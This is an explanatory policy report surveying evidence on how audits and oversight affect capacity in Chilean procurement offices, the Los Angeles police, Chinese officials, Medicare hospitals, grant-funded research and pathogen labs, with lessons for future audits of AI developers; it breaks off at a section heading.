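Public offices in Chile buy most of their goods through auctions or direct contracts. In an auction, officials publish their selection criteria on a national website and any qualified firm can bid. In a direct contract, they choose a supplier themselves, usually after getting a single quote, and give one of 21 permitted reasons for not holding an auction. Auctions take more work, but losing bidders have a reason to check that the office treated them fairly. The government had been urging officials to hold more auctions.

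The national Comptroller audits these offices for compliance with the purchasing rules. In 2011 and 2012 it gave each medium-risk office a score, based mostly on size, and audited a larger share of the offices above certain cutoffs. The offices did not know about the score, so they could not control which side of a cutoff they fell on. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared offices just above the cutoffs with offices just below. Being above a cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points and lowered the share of spending that went through auctions by 6.9 to 8.9 points. The share that went through direct contracts rose by nearly as much. The Comptroller's leaders had assumed that audits would, if anything, encourage auctions.

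The cutoff did not change whether most offices were audited, so the effect of an actual audit must have been larger than these figures. Simple division suggests a fall in auctions of 38 to 49 points, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on that range because the cutoffs changed the chance of an audit too weakly to support a precise estimate.

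Offices above the cutoffs also bought from different firms. The chance that a supplier new to the office would win a contract fell by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, from about 17%. Large firms and firms from other regions also became less likely to win. More than half of the additional direct contracts cited an emergency, which is the easiest of the 21 permitted reasons to stretch. The researchers could compare prices only for goods sold in clear units such as litres, which made up 2.2% of spending. Prices seem to have risen by 10% to 15%, but only for the half of those goods where auctions had declined most.

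To find out why officials were avoiding auctions, the researchers persuaded the Comptroller to do extra audits in 2015 and record every check. The audits covered 105 contracts in 18 offices.

| Average for each type of contract | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Infractions per 100 checks | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

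Officials who ran auctions were no more careless than the others. Auditors found slightly fewer infractions per check in auctions, but they made 2.7 times as many checks per auction. About 90% of the additional checks concerned the choice of supplier, where the two procedures differ most. If the auditors had made more checks because auctions involved more complicated purchases, they should also have made many more checks on delivery, but they did not.

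Counting faults penalises the more careful procedure because auditors check more points in it. Suppose an official makes a mistake on 2% of the points checked under either procedure. (The 2% and the numbers in the next two paragraphs are invented, except for the numbers of checks.) The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or 32%, for a direct contract with 19 checks, and rises to 64% for an auction with 51. An official running auctions would have to cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.75% to average no more faults than a colleague who uses direct contracts.

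An official who cares about the result will still hold an auction if

s·b − c > a·q·(n₁ − n₂)·F

As in the earlier example of the engineer, b is the benefit to the organisation, s is the share of it that the official feels, c is the extra effort, and F is the official's personal loss, which here applies to each fault. The chance of an audit is a, and the chance of a mistake at each check is q. An auction has n₁ checks and a direct contract has n₂.

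Suppose an auction saves the public 100 and takes the official 4 in extra effort. If the official values the public's saving at a tenth of its worth, the left side, the official's net benefit, is 6. With a one-in-four chance of an audit, a 2% error rate, 32 extra checks and a personal penalty of 50 per fault, the right side, the expected penalty, is 8. The official therefore chooses the direct contract, and the public loses the saving of 100. Doubling the penalty makes auctions even less attractive, unless it also makes the official careful enough to cut the error rate by more than half. An auditor who judged the rate of errors instead of their number would remove most of this bias.

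An infraction can harm an official personally without leading to a legal penalty. In a 2021 survey of 213 Chilean procurement officers, fewer than 20% thought that a criminal penalty, demotion or dismissal was very likely after an infraction, but 66% expected a reprimand and 45% expected damage to their careers. 73% rated the consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. The percentages are rough because only 27% of the officers contacted responded, and the survey took place ten years after the audits in the main study.

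The audits took very little time. The median officer spent five hours on one, and fewer than 4% said that audit work had ever delayed a purchase until it became an emergency. Judged only by the time they took, the audits would seem almost harmless.

By the second year, the effect on auctions had shrunk by about half, which seems odd if officials had learned something lasting about where auditors look. Gerardino and colleagues suggest that the comparison offices may have begun to respond in the same way, since many of them were audited the next year and 80% of the surveyed officers heard about audits from other offices. In that case, the measured gap would shrink even as the damage spread to more offices. Alternatively, officials may have become less worried about audits.

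An AI developer might have to choose between a short automated test and a long exercise in which experts try to misuse the model. If its auditor counts deviations from the written procedure, the expert exercise will produce more of them, even if the team performs each step equally well in both.

### A model of where audits are worth most

Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli (2023), in *Government Audits*, have a simple model of when an audit is worth its cost. It depends on state capacity, which is a government's ability to administer and enforce its own rules. As capacity rises, the chance that a local official is abusing public money (p_c) falls, but the chance that the government can enforce a punishment for abuse it discovers (p_e) rises. If successful enforcement recovers k and the audit costs a, the government should audit when

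p_c · p_e · k > a

For example, suppose that k is 100 and that the two chances always add up to one.

| State capacity | Chance of abuse | Chance of enforcement | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

If an audit costs 15, only the government with medium capacity should audit. The weakest government would find a lot of abuse but be unable to act on it, while the strongest could act but would find little.

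This result depends on how quickly abuse declines. If the chance of abuse fell only from 0.5 to 0.4 between the weakest government and the strongest, while the chance of enforcement rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the expected recovery would rise from 10 to 36, and audits would be worth most in the strongest government. The model also leaves out deterrence, since the official behaves the same whether or not an audit is coming. Cuneo and colleagues defend this omission by saying the model concerns one more audit in a system that already has many. They do not recommend abolishing audits.

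Cuneo and colleagues compare their model with 15 earlier studies. Most of these come from middle-income countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, and most found benefits. The few from more capable states have mixed results. In the United States, Calvo, Cui and Serpa found that federal oversight lengthened project delays by about 6%. In Italy, however, Vannutelli found that towns improved their budget surpluses and debt repayments when the government began assigning auditors at random instead of letting local politicians choose them. Cuneo and colleagues count Chile as support for their model, but the harm there came from an uneven checklist, which could distort officials' choices at any level of state capacity.

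### City budgets in New York State

Cuneo and colleagues added evidence from a highly capable state by studying the Single Audit, the yearly audit the American government requires of any local government that spends more than a set amount of federal money. The threshold was $750,000 from 2015 and rose to $1 million for financial years beginning on or after 1 October 2024. An outside accounting firm examines the city's accounts, internal controls and compliance with the terms of its federal grants, and a city that does badly may lose future grants.

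In New York State, crossing the threshold raised the chance of an audit by 21 to 28 percentage points. The researchers followed 271 local governments that came within $200,000 of the threshold between 2001 and 2019, and compared their budgets after years just above and just below it. They found no consistent change in taxes, revenue or spending in the year of crossing or the next six years. This may be because most audit reports contained no findings and the rest mainly concerned basic paperwork errors.

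Cuneo and colleagues overstate the precision of these results by calling them precise zeros. They estimate that crossing the threshold reduced total revenue by 0.1% in the year of crossing, with a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way. But crossing led to an audit for only about a quarter of these cities, so the margin of error for the effect of an audit itself is roughly four times as wide, or about 18 points. The study makes a very large effect on revenue unlikely but could easily miss a moderate one.

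Budget totals are also a crude measure of how well a city works. A parks department that stopped wasting $20,000 and spent it on better playgrounds would have the same budget. Administrative spending did not clearly rise, which is weak evidence against a heavy paperwork burden, but the study has no data on staff time, resignations or the quality of services. The study supports the researchers' suggestion that the federal government could raise the threshold, as it later did, and spare some small cities an audit. It can't show what would happen if all cities stopped being audited, because even the cities just below the threshold knew they might cross it the following year.

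### Where AI developers would fall in the model

In the model, the chance that an AI developer breaks its safety commitments depends mostly on the developer, while the chance of enforcement depends on the state and its auditors. Developers resemble New York's well-run cities in having very skilled staff, but their managers have commercial reasons to cut corners that city clerks don't have. Enforcement will probably be weak at first, because no state has yet run such audits and the auditors have few settled standards.

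The first AI audits may therefore accomplish little for the same reason that audits accomplish little in weak states, even if the developers are highly capable. If audits became more useful as auditors and regulators gained experience, AI developers would move towards the middle of the model. In that case, finding that the first few audits changed nothing would be poor evidence that developers had been keeping their promises.

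The value of k also differs. A city can repay a misspent grant, but nobody can recover the losses from a catastrophe, so for an AI audit k is mainly the harm that a developer avoids by correcting a fault in time. Suppose one developer in a hundred has a dangerous fault, enforcement works nine times in ten, and the avoided harm is worth 10,000. The expected benefit is 90, far above an audit cost of 15, even though abuse is rarer than in any row of the table. This holds only if the auditor finds the fault before it does damage, and a review of last year's conduct may come too late.

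Cuneo and colleagues also extend the model to explain why capable governments audit so much. A politician who fears being blamed for a scandal counts a lower risk of blame as a benefit of auditing, and may then demand audits that recover less than they cost. Legislators may well have the same motive for demanding audits of AI developers.

### Complaints against the Los Angeles police

The Los Angeles Police Department tightened its investigation of complaints in 1998 and relaxed it in 2002. The investigations had the central feature of a penalty-focused audit, since investigators decided whether an officer had broken a rule and the department punished those who had. Unlike scheduled audits, they began in response to complaints.

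The first change followed a scandal over crimes by members of an anti-gang unit in the Rampart area. The department began to investigate every complaint, and the number of complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. It dismissed 60 officers in 1998, compared with an average of 13 a year removed for misconduct between 1992 and 1997. Even innocent officers suffered, because the department would not promote or transfer anyone with an open complaint, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months. By late 2002 the backlog had become unmanageable, so the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, without publicising the change.

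In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) found that arrests per reported crime fell by 40% after the first change and returned to their 1998 level by 2006. For the most serious category of crimes, which includes murder, robbery and burglary, the rate fell by 29% and later recovered about half of that drop. The paper's title is the officers' term for driving past trouble in a patrol car.

Prendergast compares the city police with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices nearby communities and did not change its complaints system. The department's ratio of arrests to crimes varied by no more than 4%. The ratio was also fairly steady at nine sheriff's stations surrounded by areas the city police cover, so a general change in crime or public attitudes is an unlikely explanation. The second change provides especially good evidence because it resulted from an administrative backlog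 and was unknown to the public. The evidence from the first is less clear because that change followed a scandal and most of the fall in arrests came about two years later. Prendergast attributes the delay to slow investigations, which meant that officers took time to realise how much a complaint could hurt them.

In his model, stricter oversight could either improve policing or stop it altogether. An officer decides whether to confront a suspect and, if so, whether to use excessive force. A suspect may complain about force, and a victim of the crime may complain if the officer does nothing. Confrontations can escalate, so even an officer who intends to use no excessive force risks a justified complaint.

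In this invented example, confronting a suspect properly is worth 5 to the officer after subtracting the effort involved, and excessive force adds 30 by making an arrest more likely. Officers use excessive force one time in ten when they don't intend to, and nine times in ten when they do. The penalty is 100, and the table shows how much the officer gains from each choice.

| Oversight | Drive past | Confront without excessive force | Confront with excessive force |
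|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of incidents of force lead to a penalty | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 80% of incidents of force lead to a penalty | 0 | −3 | −37 |
| As above, plus an expected penalty of 4 for driving past | −4 | −3 | −37 |

The officer uses excessive force when oversight is weak. If oversight of force becomes stricter and nothing else changes, the officer drives past instead of acting. The officer polices properly only when there is also a modest penalty for inaction.

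Prendergast argues that Los Angeles strengthened suspects' oversight of the police but not victims'. Victims can seldom tell whether the police investigated well, because most crimes do not lead to an arrest even when the police do their best. In the first quarter of 2005, investigators upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, but only nine concerned a failure to investigate properly. Those figures come from after the rules were relaxed, so they are only indirect evidence about 1998. Arrests for drug offences, which usually have no victim to complain, fell by about 40%, compared with 34% for other offences. The small difference also suggests that complaints from victims did little to keep officers working.

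Officers' fear of punishment lasted longer than the fall in arrests. In 1999, 80% said they feared being punished for an honest mistake, and 65% still said so in 2009, years after arrests had recovered. Surveys of fear may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour. The recovery also counts against the prediction that penalties do lasting damage to motivation, although some of it may have come from newer officers.

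### Lost capacity or restraint

Fewer arrests would be an improvement if the arrests that stopped had been unjustified. After the department relaxed its rules in 2002, recorded use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third, and street stops rose from about 587,000 a year to an average of 875,000 between 2004 and 2006. The stricter system may therefore have protected some people from the police, but the data on force begin only in 2001, so they can't be used to tell whether force fell when the system was introduced.

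Twenty years later, the city reduced police activity on purpose. Officers had learned for decades to pull drivers over for a broken taillight in the hope of finding drugs or weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minor police encounters plummet after LAPD put limits on stopping drivers* (2022), and a policy that took effect in 2022 restricted such stops. American Police Beat (2022) reports that stops for minor violations fell by 40%. They made up 12% of all stops between April and August, down from 21% in the same months of 2021. Because a 40% fall in activity was a sign of trouble in 2002 but intended in 2022, the size of the fall alone is weak evidence of an organisation's capacity.

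After 1998, arrests for violent crime fell about as much as others, and arrests per homicide fell from 1.08 to 0.67. If officers had been exercising restraint, they should have cut minor arrests and kept making serious ones. Between 1998 and 2002, homicides rose by 49% in the city and stayed level in the sheriff's areas. City homicides then fell by 35% by 2006. Before 1998, homicides had been falling faster in the city than in the sheriff's areas, so part of the rise may have been a rebound from an unusual decline. Prendergast draws no conclusion about crime as a whole. Still, the evidence points to a real loss of policing, probably mixed with some worthwhile restraint.

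Other research shows that oversight does not always have this effect. Campbell, who studied a federal investigation of the Seattle police, notes that more officers reduce crime, but that researchers know relatively little about which police activities can be cut safely. *Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) examined federal and state investigations into patterns of misconduct by police departments. Homicides and total crime fell on average after an investigation began, unless it followed a widely publicised killing. In those cases both rose sharply, with almost 900 more homicides than the researchers would have expected.

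Devi and Fryer's leading explanation for the rise is that officers suddenly did less. In Chicago, encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the announcement, although new rules on documenting stops took effect there at about the same time. Few cities had a notorious killing, and public anger might have changed both crime and policing without an investigation. Prendergast makes a related comparison in Los Angeles. Arrests relative to serious crime fell by 18% after the 1992 acquittal of the officers who had beaten Rodney King, which led to days of riots, and by 39% after the 1998 change in the complaints system.

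A scheduled yearly AI audit is more like the investigations that began in calm conditions. An audit that a regulator orders the week after a disaster could affect staff quite differently, even with the same checklist.

### China's anti-corruption campaign

From 2012, China's leaders ran an unusually long and severe anti-corruption campaign. Inspectors reached local governments at different times, so Wang (2022), in *Frightened Mandarins*, could compare officials' work before and after an inspection with work in places not yet inspected. After inspections, officials proposed less land for development, even for projects less likely to involve corruption. Revenue collection and environmental regulation suffered similarly.

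Wang argues that officials rely on informal practices to complete everyday tasks, and that inspections frightened them away from these practices. For instance, an official might settle a disagreement about a permit by telephoning a friend in another department, which saves weeks but could look like favouritism to an inspector. The result for the less suspicious projects makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to lost bribes, which seemed to be part of why Brazilian officials bought less. The fall in land development could also reflect restraint, because local governments can build too much. Restraint is a less convincing explanation for environmental regulation, where inactive officials leave polluters alone.

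A 2016 commentary in Hong Kong Free Press describes the same behaviour. It says that local officials were slow to spend trillions of yuan that the central government had approved for investment, because doing nothing had become the safest strategy. The article offers no measurements, so it illustrates Wang's findings more than it supports them.

The campaign also seems to have changed who joined the civil service. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China’s Entry-Level Civil Servants* summarises a 2020 study by Jiang, Shao and Zhang. For each additional senior official under investigation in a province, that year's recruits from the province reported 22% fewer college activities and 19% to 25% fewer significant achievements than average. The share from poorer families also fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. The researchers argue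 that able and poorer candidates had counted on informal income to make up for low salaries, and went elsewhere when the campaign removed it.

This is consistent with the finding that fewer high-ability Brazilian students became civil servants after audits. But it would be a weak basis for predicting resignations at AI developers, where staff earn high salaries and have no income from bribes to lose. If AI audits drive people away, the cause is more likely to be tedious work or fear of blame.

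### Medicare's audits of hospitals

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for each inpatient stay, set by the category of diagnosis. A hospital keeps whatever it does not spend on treatment (Shi 2023, *Monitoring for Waste*, appendix). This gives hospitals a reason to treat patients cheaply, but also to admit people who could safely go home. Medicare hired private contractors to review past admissions and took back its payment when they decided a patient had not needed to stay.

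Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared hospitals on either side of the boundaries between the regions of Medicare's audit contractors, because some contractors audited much more aggressively than others. Every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, rather than from payments that the auditors recovered.

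Shi tested whether these savings came from turning away people who needed care, using a later rule that made an audit more likely when a patient spent fewer midnights in hospital. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight would spend one fewer midnight in hospital than otherwise similar patients who arrived just before, so hospitals had a stronger reason not to admit them. Shi found no evidence that the audits harmed the health of the patients whose admission they affected. Unlike the Los Angeles police, hospitals seem to have given up mostly low-value work.

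The audits also led hospitals to invest in technology for assessing whether a patient needed admission. This is an example of an audit increasing an organisation's knowledge. The audits raised hospitals' administrative costs, but mostly at the start.

*The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers* (Shi 2021), an early draft, estimated that hospitals spent $173 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. If that ratio also applied to the published savings, hospitals would have spent another $4 to $5 for each dollar spent on audits. The government's savings would still be much larger than the combined cost, but those savings overstate the gain to society. Suppose Medicare pays $8,000 for an unnecessary stay that costs the hospital $5,000 to provide. Preventing the stay saves Medicare $8,000 but frees only $5,000 worth of staff time and supplies, because the other $3,000 is profit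 that the hospital loses.

Shi's results are the best evidence in this group that a penalty-focused audit can improve professional judgement. Auditors examined the key decision of whether a patient needed a hospital bed, so a hospital could reduce its penalties by making that decision better. A Chilean official, by contrast, could reduce infractions simply by choosing a procedure with fewer steps.

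### Penalties, clear rules and visible inaction

The table compares the cases on three features that the theory suggests should matter.

| Case | Penalty | Clarity of rules | Could overseers see inaction or a less careful choice? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean offices | Mostly reprimands and harm to careers | Detailed checklist | Yes, but they checked it lightly | Fewer auctions |
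| New York cities | Possible loss of future grants | Written accounting and grant rules | Only partly, through the accounts | No clear change in budgets |
| Los Angeles police | Blocked promotion, suspension or dismissal | Hard to apply in a confrontation | Seldom | Fewer arrests, including for serious crimes |
| Chinese officials | Investigation for corruption | Unclear for informal practices | Seldom, at least at first | Less development and weaker regulation |
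| American hospitals | Loss of the payment for a stay | Required medical judgement | Yes, because patients and revenue went elsewhere | Fewer unnecessary admissions |

Heavier penalties do not reliably produce worse results. Chilean officials expected little legal punishment and still avoided auctions, while hospitals facing costly repayments made better decisions. The harshest penalties, in Los Angeles and China, coincided with the broadest withdrawal from work, but those were also the places where inaction was safest.

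Clear rules were not enough to prevent harm either. In Chile, the detail of the checklist contributed to the harm. Medical necessity was much less clearly defined, but a hospital could reduce its risk by investing in better assessments. This fits the earlier engineer example, in which penalties improved work when reasonable effort could prevent faults.

The difference between the cases that best fits the results is whether inaction carried a penalty. A hospital that turned away too many patients lost revenue and risked lawsuits, so it had good reason to refuse only the doubtful cases. A police officer who drove past a crime usually lost nothing. But five cases are far too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many other ways. For example, the repayments fell on hospitals as organisations, whereas officials in Chile, China and Los Angeles bore much of the burden personally.

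The American AI laws fine companies, which makes them more like Medicare's audits, unless managers pass the blame down to whoever ran the test. Auditors will be able to see only some kinds of inaction. They can tell when nobody ran a test that the developer's safety framework promised, but an engineer who notices a strange result and decides not to investigate may leave no record of it.

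## Time records, staff surveys and output studies

Most of the natural experiments measured capacity indirectly, through prices, budgets or arrests. Other researchers have measured it more directly, by asking staff how they spend their hours, scoring how much freedom managers allow them, or comparing a field's output with its spending. Few of these studies have a comparable group without oversight, so they provide better evidence that capacity fell than that audits caused the fall.

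### Time spent on research grants

The best-known figures come from American universities. The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), through which federal agencies and universities try to reduce research paperwork, surveys scientists who lead federally funded projects. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reported that 42% of the research time these scientists spent on such projects went to meeting requirements rather than to active research. By 2018 the share was 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, according to *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025). The 2018 survey was still the latest that Masucci listed in March 2025.

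The 44% figure covers much more than compliance. The 2012 survey gives a breakdown.

| Activity | Share of federally funded research time |
|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% |
| Writing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% |
| Writing reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% |

The largest requirement is writing proposals, which scientists would have to do even if nobody checked how they spent the money. Without proposals, the share falls to about 27%, and much of this is ordinary management of money and staff. Some of the rest protects people or animals. Rewriting a consent form, for example, may be tedious, but it can stop a patient from being misled. Among scientists whose work involved human or animal subjects, the ethics and animal care reviews took by far the most time.

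Schneider and colleagues also grouped scientists by the number of requirements they faced. The 6% with the fewest estimated that they lost 31% of their research time, while the quarter with the most estimated that they lost 46%. The additional requirements may not account for all of this 15-percentage-point difference, because the groups also do different kinds of work. A medical researcher running a clinical trial, for example, works differently from a mathematician. Even so, the comparison suggests that most of the 42% would remain after a large cut in regulation.

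The share of time scientists reported spending on requirements rose by only two percentage points between 2012 and 2018, although Masucci cites a 172% increase in new or substantially changed regulations between 2013 and 2023. Many of those rules arrived after the last survey. Universities may also have hired administrators to absorb the work, or the scientists' estimates may be too rough to show a gradual change.

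Only 26% of the scientists invited in 2012 responded. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) describes the first survey, in which 6,081 of 23,325 responded, also 26%. Scientists who are angry about paperwork have more reason to answer a survey about it, though some may be too busy with the paperwork to respond. If those who did not respond in 2012 lost 30% of their time, the true average would have been about 33%.

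Faculty appear much less burdened in a different survey. In Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019), tenured and tenure-track staff reported working an average of 54.8 hours a week, including 22.1 on teaching and 21.6 on scholarship and research. That leaves about 11 hours, or a fifth of the week, for everything else, including administration. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because an afternoon spent on a grant proposal could count as scholarship in one and as a requirement in the other.

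Some of the lost time also comes from how universities respond to the rules. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) notes that universities worried about breaking a rule often interpret it in the strictest way, even when a more lenient reading would comply. A survey of scientists can't be used to separate the work a regulator demanded from the work a university added. A staff survey at an AI developer would have the same problem if the company's lawyers asked for three signatures where the law required one.

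Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* quotes FDP findings that the burden comes from many requirements rather than a few onerous ones. That may matter for a developer that answers to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, because each regulator could reasonably regard its own demands as light. The scientists in the 2012 survey thought that enough administrative support would return about four hours a week to research, cutting the share of time spent on requirements from 42% to about 31%.

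### One hospital's reporting costs

Hospitals in the United States report quality measures to government bodies and private rating organisations. In *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting*, Saraswathula and colleagues (2023) interviewed the staff who did this work at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and estimated how long each step took in 2018. Reporting 162 different measures took 108,478 hours of staff time, which cost about $5 million. Outside vendors cost another $600,000.

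That is equivalent to about 54 full-time employees working 2,000 hours a year each, which may be a small part of the staff at this large hospital. The estimate depends on people's memory of the previous year, and other hospitals may organise the work differently.

The cost depended heavily on how the hospital gathered the data.

| Source of the data | Number of measures | Staff cost per measure per year |
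|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 96 | $37,554 |
| Staff reading patients' charts | 26 | $33,871 |
| Electronic records | 4 | $1,902 |

Measures based on insurance claims accounted for more than 70% of the staff cost, which surprised the researchers because the hospital has to bill insurers anyway. Each electronic measure cost about a twentieth as much as a claims-based one, although there were only four of them and they may have covered simpler matters. AI developers have a better chance than most hospitals of keeping reporting costs low, because their testing software can write logs automatically.

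Saraswathula and colleagues deliberately left out the time that staff spent improving care, so their total is a fairly clean measure of the cost of reporting. It can't be used to judge whether reporting was worthwhile. A ward that learned from its figures that too many patients were catching infections might save far more than it spent on reporting. Two-thirds of the measures concerned outcomes, so the work was partly reporting results rather than proving that rules had been followed.

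### Hours lost and hours spent on useful checking

A timesheet gives the hours that an audit took, whereas the loss of capacity depends on what those hours replaced and what they produced. A rough calculation is

net hours lost = A − U − S

where A is the time recorded as audit work, U is the part of it that the team needed to spend anyway to do its job properly, and S is the time that the work saves later.

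Suppose, hypothetically, that a testing team records 100 hours of audit work. It spends 30 hours rerunning a test because nobody could reproduce the original result, 20 organising logs, and 50 reformatting documents. The organised logs save 15 hours when the next model arrives. If the rerun counts as useful testing, the net loss is 100 − 30 − 15, or 55 hours. If the rerun also showed that the original result was wrong, the audit might have been well worth the full 100 hours.

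To separate these hours, staff would have to record each task's purpose as well as its length, and they will sometimes disagree about the purpose. A tester may call a rerun a waste of time because it confirmed the first result, although nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

### Autonomy and monitoring in Nigeria and Ghana

Time spent is an input, and a team that loses hours could still achieve as much. Rasul and Rogger examined results by comparing how Nigerian government organisations managed their staff with how many public projects they finished. There were about 4,700 projects, mostly roads, buildings and small dams. IGC's *Managing bureaucrats* reports that independent teams that included engineers assessed whether each one was complete. This strengthens the study because the measure of success did not depend on officials' opinions of their managers.

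To score management, the researchers adapted a method that Bloom and Van Reenen had developed for companies. Interviewers asked senior officials open questions about daily practice and scored the answers against a written scale. The autonomy score covered how far staff at all levels contributed to policy and how flexibly they could reorganise when a project ran into difficulty. The incentives and monitoring score covered whether managers tracked performance, reviewed it and rewarded good work. The researchers then put the scores on a common scale to compare each organisation with the average.

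Rasul and Rogger (2013) reported in their working paper *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* that organisations with one standard deviation more autonomy had an 18% higher completion rate. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average organisation and one with more autonomy than five-sixths of the others. In the 2018 version, they again found higher completion rates in organisations with more autonomy, and found lower rates in those with more incentives and monitoring.

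These findings are correlations, and weak departments may attract more monitoring, just as troubled organisations attract regulators. If close monitoring raised a weak department's completion rate from 30% to 35%, while a stronger department without it finished 60% of its projects, comparing the two would make monitoring look harmful even though it had helped. Governments may also give more autonomy to departments that have already performed well, which would make autonomy look more useful than it is.

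Having 4,700 projects does little to solve this problem, because the comparison rests on 63 management scores, one for each organisation. The monitoring was also mostly internal performance management rather than compliance auditing.

Rasul and colleagues (2017) described the Nigerian results only as partial correlations. Rasul, Rogger and Williams repeated the work in Ghana in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, combining progress reports on 3,600 projects with a management survey. They again found that autonomy was associated with more completed work, and incentives and monitoring with less. A version published in 2021 added that the link with monitoring was less negative where tasks were clearly defined beforehand, as the multitask model would predict if clear tasks leave less of the valuable work unmeasured.

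Finding a similar result in a second country makes it less likely that the Nigerian result was due to chance. But governments in both countries may have sent more monitors to departments that were already weak. The Punjab experiment assigned autonomy at random, so it is better evidence that at least some of the benefit of autonomy is real.

### Approval of software changes

Software teams face a similar choice when they change a running program, between review by colleagues on the team and approval by someone outside it. The long-running DORA research programme, now owned by Google, surveys software staff about their working practices and results. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that approval by an outside manager or board was associated with less frequent releases, longer delays and slower recovery from failures, but not with a lower share of failed changes.

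Outside approval would be hard to defend if it slowed teams down without preventing failures, but surveys can't easily establish this because companies choose their own approval processes. A bank with old, fragile software has more reason to require outside approval, and its releases would probably be slow without it. If approval prevented many failures there, the bank's failure rate might fall to that of other companies, and a survey would then find no link between approval and failure. The surveys also cover approval given before a change, whereas AI audits will usually take place after a model is released.

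The same respondents described both the approval process and their team's performance. Someone who resents the approval board may remember more of its delays, and an engineer may not know how often changes fail elsewhere in the company. The programme recruited many respondents through professional networks, so enthusiasts for fast releases were probably overrepresented. More responses from the same networks would make the estimates more precise but would not correct these biases.

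Self-reports are still the only practical source for some parts of capacity, such as how often engineers keep quiet about a strange result. They are also more useful for tracking change than for measuring a total. If the same people exaggerate their paperwork by a fifth every year, a rise from 10 hours to 15 will appear as a rise from 12 to 18, which overstates the hours but still shows the correct 50% increase. The percentage will be wrong if the audit itself changes how much people exaggerate, for instance because staff hope that a high number will persuade lawmakers to repeal the audit requirement.

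### Pathogen research after 2001

Laboratory work on dangerous pathogens may be the closest parallel to AI safety testing. A scientist who grows anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine handles the same material as someone planning an attack. Likewise, an AI tester who tries to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen has to produce dangerous text to learn how to block it. Rules meant to prevent a catastrophe can therefore slow down protective work. Casadevall and Relman suggested in *Pathogen Security* that American controls might do this by hindering research on countermeasures.

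The controls tightened after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 barred some people from working with listed pathogens, required laboratories to register, and set up security vetting for anyone seeking access (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018, *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*).

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared publications on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus before and after 2002 with those on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium not covered by the controls. According to Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, the number of papers per $1 million of American research funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, but did not change for *Klebsiella*.

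Yet both fields grew, with more papers and more new researchers. Dias and colleagues found that turnover rose among researchers on the controlled pathogens but not among those on *Klebsiella*, so the field may have lost experience even as it gained people. Several feared harms did not appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few institutions had come to control access to the work. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria.

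The main difficulty is that funding rose roughly sixfold at the same time. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reports that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had $270 million for bioterrorism research in 2002 and between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion in 2003. If the number of papers had stayed the same, that increase alone would have cut papers per dollar by about as much as they fell in anthrax research.

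A growing field can appear to collapse when its output is measured in papers per dollar. In an invented example, a field publishes 17 papers with $1 million in funding, then 30 with $10 million. It produces 13 more papers, but its papers per million dollars fall from 17 to 3.

A sudden increase in funding often produces less research per dollar, regardless of regulation. New laboratories take years to build, new researchers have to learn the work, and papers appear long after the grants that paid for them. Some of the money may also have gone to vaccine development, which produces fewer papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* helps to rule out a general change in scientific publishing, but it doesn't correct for the funding surge, because the new money was for pathogens that could be used as weapons, not for *Klebsiella*.

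Researchers' accounts suggest that the rules caused part of the loss. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that the paperwork made their work take twice as long. Money meant for research went to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory, whereas newcomers now waited six to nine months to enter even the level below it.

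Much of that delay comes from vetting people before they start, which is more like advance approval than an audit. The paperwork is more comparable to auditing. Scientists had to record precise volumes even when they moved a sample between containers within a laboratory, and Casman thought that making the paperwork less absurd would help a great deal. Papers per dollar also doesn't account for any theft the rules prevented, which was their purpose. In a similar calculation for AI, such as tests completed per million dollars, every dollar spent on protecting a model from theft would count as waste.

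### What an AI developer could measure
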